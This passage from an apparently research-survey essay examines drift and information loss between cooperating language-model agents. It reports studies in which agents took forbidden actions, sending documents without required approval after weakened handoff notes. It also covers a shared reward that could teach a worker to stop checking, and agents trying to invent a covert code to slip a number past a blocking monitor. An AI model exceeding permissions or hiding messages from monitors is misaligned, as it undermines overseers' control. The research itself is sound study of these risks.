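| Smallest unit with its own credit | The whole plan | One duty, model size or link between workers | One milestone or plan |
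| Do workers see the overall task? | The first does, and the others apparently do | Yes | Yes |
| Do workers learn? | No | No | No |

None of the three rewards depends on whether a worker did what its instruction said. In E³-Orch, some of the pressure towards clear wording comes from the prompt instead. It asks the manager for self-contained subtasks because a worker will see only its subtask and the results it depends on. (The worker's prompt in fact includes the overall task as well, "for context only".)

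E³-Orch also provides the best evidence against a private code. Its manager trained with workers based on Qwen2.5-7B and then, without further training, directed GPT-5-mini instead. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 77.2% of shopping tasks alone and 89.4% with the manager. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 45.7%. If the manager had learned phrases that only the Qwen workers understood, those phrases should have confused GPT-5-mini. Some of the gain surely comes from dividing the task and continuing after a poor result, and GPT-5-mini could fall back on the overall task when a subtask was unclear. But the result fits the robot tests, where a manager's rewordings also helped a worker it hadn't trained with.

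### If the workers learned too

In MiniRTS, the most damaging part of the drift was the change in the worker's interpretation of words such as "swordman". Freezing the workers prevents that change, but training a managing model and a working model together on a shared reward would reintroduce it. In Zhang's collection, ten entries use a shared reward and fifteen combine several kinds of reward.

A manager and worker that are both pretrained models start with good English, so the more likely danger is the one suspected with "swordman", a misreading that earns more reward than the ordinary reading. If the manager writes "check the previous answer" and the worker succeeds more often by solving the problem again from the beginning, the shared reward would reinforce this, and "check" would gradually come to mean "solve again". Final accuracy would rise even though the worker had stopped checking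 previous answers.

Researchers could test for this more easily than Jacob and colleagues could in MiniRTS. They could ask the worker to check answers with planted mistakes, both before and after joint training, and count how often it points out the mistakes. They could also give the trained worker and the original one the same fixed instructions, so that the manager's strategy wouldn't affect the comparison.

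In one variant of the Conductor, a learning model reads its own messages. Nielsen and colleagues trained it for another 20 rounds in which it could see its first plan and the result, then write a second plan or accept the answer. In principle, its first plan could come to contain signals that only the model itself could use on its second attempt. This seems unlikely because the additional training was short and the frozen workers still had to follow both plans. The experiment measured only the accuracy of the answers, which rose from an average of 61.9% to 63.0% across three tests.

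### Information lost without training

Research on language-model agents often uses the term "semantic drift" for a process that involves no learning. The model's parameters stay fixed, and only its context (the text it has to take into account) changes. *Mimosa Framework* (2026), for example, applies the term to an agent that gradually moves away from its original objective as its context grows longer. Other researchers call this goal drift.

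A chain of agents can lose information in the same way. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a technical report on a product to an agent acting as an engineer. A second agent wrote an advertisement from the engineer's interpretation alone, and a third polished the advertisement without seeing the earlier material. GPT-5 then scored the result against the report from 1 (full agreement) to 10 (invented claims). An omission such as calling a device "beach-ready" when it was waterproof only in pools would score between 4 and 6.

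The average score was 6.4 across five products with three runs each. The researchers counted 61 departures from the reports, or about four per advertisement. Of these, 32 were omissions, 24 exaggerations, 3 misrepresentations and 2 inventions.

They attribute the drift to the later agents' lack of access to the original report. The experiment can't confirm this, because it had no version in which those agents could read the report, and advertisements exaggerate and leave out limitations even when one person writes them from start to finish. GPT-5 scored only the final version, so the scores don't show which step did the most harm.

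*EAIR* (2026) studied a chain in which a company manager's tentative remark about a deal passes through summaries and a customer database and may end up in an email to the customer. The first summary removed the manager's expression of uncertainty in 137 of 146 cases, but the scope of the deal changed in at most 3.3% of cases at any step.

The decision's status most often went wrong first in the database, where an agent had to choose one of four values. This happened in 41 episodes, compared with 15 for a later summary and 9 for the draft email. Having only four values may have made it hard to record a remark like "probably fine". The system caught 60 of the 96 episodes with some sign of drift before anything wrong reached the customer.

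Removing time pressure and using a mild rule for merging records each reduced the number of emails with a wrong status to 5 out of 30. Without time pressure, however, the agents failed to send 17 emails instead of 9, and the number of accurate emails fell from 12 to 8. With the mild rule, they sent as many emails as before, and 16 were accurate. Counting only the emails with a wrong status would make the two changes look equally good.

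### When a requirement becomes a remark

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the pattern seen in *EAIR*, where a topic survives but loses its force. In one of its tasks, an agent wants to send a document to an outside company, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewer notices this. The note to the next agent mentions the approval but calls it a formality that shouldn't delay the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

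Sun and colleagues kept the facts and permissions the same and varied only how the note was produced. The table shows the results for five methods, with 48 runs each. A note counts as weakened if it no longer makes the action depend on the missing condition or omits information needed to act on that condition.

| How the note passed on the requirement | Weakened notes (%) | Forbidden actions (%) |
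|---|---|---|
| Copied directly | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Light summary | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Normal handoff | 100.0 | 54.2 |
| Compressed over several steps | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Compressed more aggressively over several steps | 100.0 | 79.2 |

The notes caused the forbidden actions, since restoring the missing information almost eliminated them. In another test, 64 weakened notes led to forbidden actions 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers added a stop label, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. It was 7.0% when they left out only the stop label, and zero when they left out any one of the other three.

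The design may exaggerate how much is lost between the note and the action. The last agent was told to treat the note as authoritative and to stop for an explicit requirement but not for a caveat, so an agent that went ahead after reading about a "formality" was following its instructions. The compression steps were also simulated within a single response, so they don't show what several separate agents would do. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that a summary can keep every topic and still leave out what the next agent must not do.

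A message can also become more influential without any change in its wording. Huang and colleagues tested a chain of five agents that planned a medical treatment. The second agent recommended the right plan, and the third, playing a senior doctor with biased judgement, recommended a wrong one. The final plan was right in all ten runs. The researchers then told the last two agents in their prompts that the third was highly experienced, and warned them that authorities can be wrong. The final plan was now wrong in all ten runs. As in pragmatic drift, the response changed while the words stayed the same, but here the cause was a sentence in a prompt, and deleting it would undo the change.

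### What the sender hasn't understood yet

Some losses happen before an agent writes a message. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), language models try to learn how simulated worlds work. Either one agent plays all eight rounds and remembers everything, or eight agents play one round each, and each after the first gets only a 300-character note from the one before.

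All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four, and the notes didn't preserve between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history. The loss was greatest in worlds where a rule becomes visible only after several rounds. There was no such loss in worlds that a model learned within two rounds or couldn't learn at all. An agent that has seen only one round doesn't know which details will matter later, so it can't choose the right ones for the note. Instructions on what to write didn't help, and stronger models had the same problem in harder worlds.

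This differs from the drift in MiniRTS because every word in the notes may have kept its ordinary meaning. It also limits what better wording can achieve.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple formula for loss in a chain. If each step preserves the original intent with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, the share lost after $k$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k$$

If each step loses 3% of the information, five steps lose 14.1% and ten lose 26.3%. The book presents this as a conceptual model, not a measurement, and the experiments suggest that a single rate is too simple. In *EAIR*, the first step removed 94% of the expressions of uncertainty, while the scope of the deal remained almost intact. The formula also doesn't allow for lost information to return, but some agents in *EAIR* caught errors that earlier agents had made.

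### Two kinds of drift

In MiniRTS, the worker came to respond differently to the same sentence, "build a swordman". In a weakened handoff, the sentence itself changes, and the next agent responds to it much as a person might. Someone who read only that the approval was a formality might send the document too.

The two problems therefore need different tests. Replacing the worker with a person can expose a private reading of "swordman", but to find a requirement dropped from a handoff note, someone has to compare the note with its source. A trained orchestrator with frozen workers may need both tests, since it can leave out part of the user's request or discover odd phrases that its workers happen to respond to.

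| | Manager and worker both learn | Only the manager learns | Nobody learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | MiniRTS | The Conductor | Handoff notes |
| What can change | The choice of sentence and the response to it | The choice of sentence | The information in the messages |
| Where the change is stored | In both networks' parameters | In the manager's parameters | In the context and any saved records |
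| How to detect it | Give the sentence to a person or an earlier worker | Compare the sentence with the task, and try other workers | Compare the message with its source |

Drift within a context is easier to undo, because the next conversation starts with the same model. But that model will tend to make the same mistake again, as the 137 missing expressions of uncertainty suggest. Saved records make the problem last longer, because once an agent has entered "approved" in a database, later agents can read it long after the conversation has ended.

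A private code seems harder to develop within a context than through training. Huang and colleagues asked one agent to convey the number 35,000 to another while a third blocked every message that contained a number. In each of ten runs, the first two agents had ten attempts to find a code, with feedback after each attempt. They never succeeded, because the hints were either plain enough for the third agent to block or too vague for the second to understand. The agents all used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and the feedback was minimal, so the result is weak evidence about what current models could do. Still, it fits how the two processes differ, since thousands of rewarded attempts in training can build a convention that neither side would have found in a few rounds of conversation.

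Another difference is that a language model can reply. The MiniRTS worker could not request a definition of "swordman". A worker in E³-Orch can report that it failed and give a reason, and the manager can use this when it sets the next milestone. The basic Conductor can't do this, because it writes the whole plan before any worker starts.

The ability to ask doesn't help a worker that sees no problem. Huang and colleagues found that agents with fixed roles often carried on with their own step when they should have asked for clarification. The note about a "formality" wasn't ambiguous, so the next agent had little reason to ask. Checking the permission itself worked better. When Sun and colleagues added a prompt to check for authorization, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although the notes were as weak as before. A later agent that relied on the same notes without this prompt could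 still take forbidden actions.

### Is ordinary language a good channel?

These losses may support the view that language models shouldn't talk to one another in ordinary language. A model has to compress a situation it represents in thousands of numbers into a few sentences, and the next model has to reconstruct the situation from them. Words also have several meanings, and polite or fluent phrasing can hide whether something is required. TALAR gives this view some support, because its manager learned faster with a code made for the task than by choosing sentences.

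The handoff experiments are weaker evidence for this resemblance than they first appear. In the comparison between one agent and a chain of eight, the single agent succeeded with a full history that was also text. Agents in the chain received only part of that history, so the problem was how little text each agent passed on. Sun and colleagues also fixed their notes by adding words.

Language has practical advantages too. The Conductor can send the same kind of message to GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, whose developers offer access through text, and E³-Orch's manager could work with GPT-5-mini without any adjustment. If managers sent learned vectors instead, every new worker would first have to learn the code. Text also lets an observer compare a message with its source. If two models exchanged learned vectors, an observer could still notice that a document had gone out without approval, but would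 have trouble finding the step at which the approval requirement was lost.

A compromise is to keep the sentences and put the most important information in fixed fields, such as the stop label that Sun and colleagues restored. The syntax of the fields seems to matter little, since COLLATOR scored 94.3% and 94.1% on a mathematics test with two different plan formats. The permitted values matter more. In *EAIR*, the decision's status most often went wrong in the database field with four values, so a field can introduce errors if it has no suitable value for a decision that nobody has made yet.
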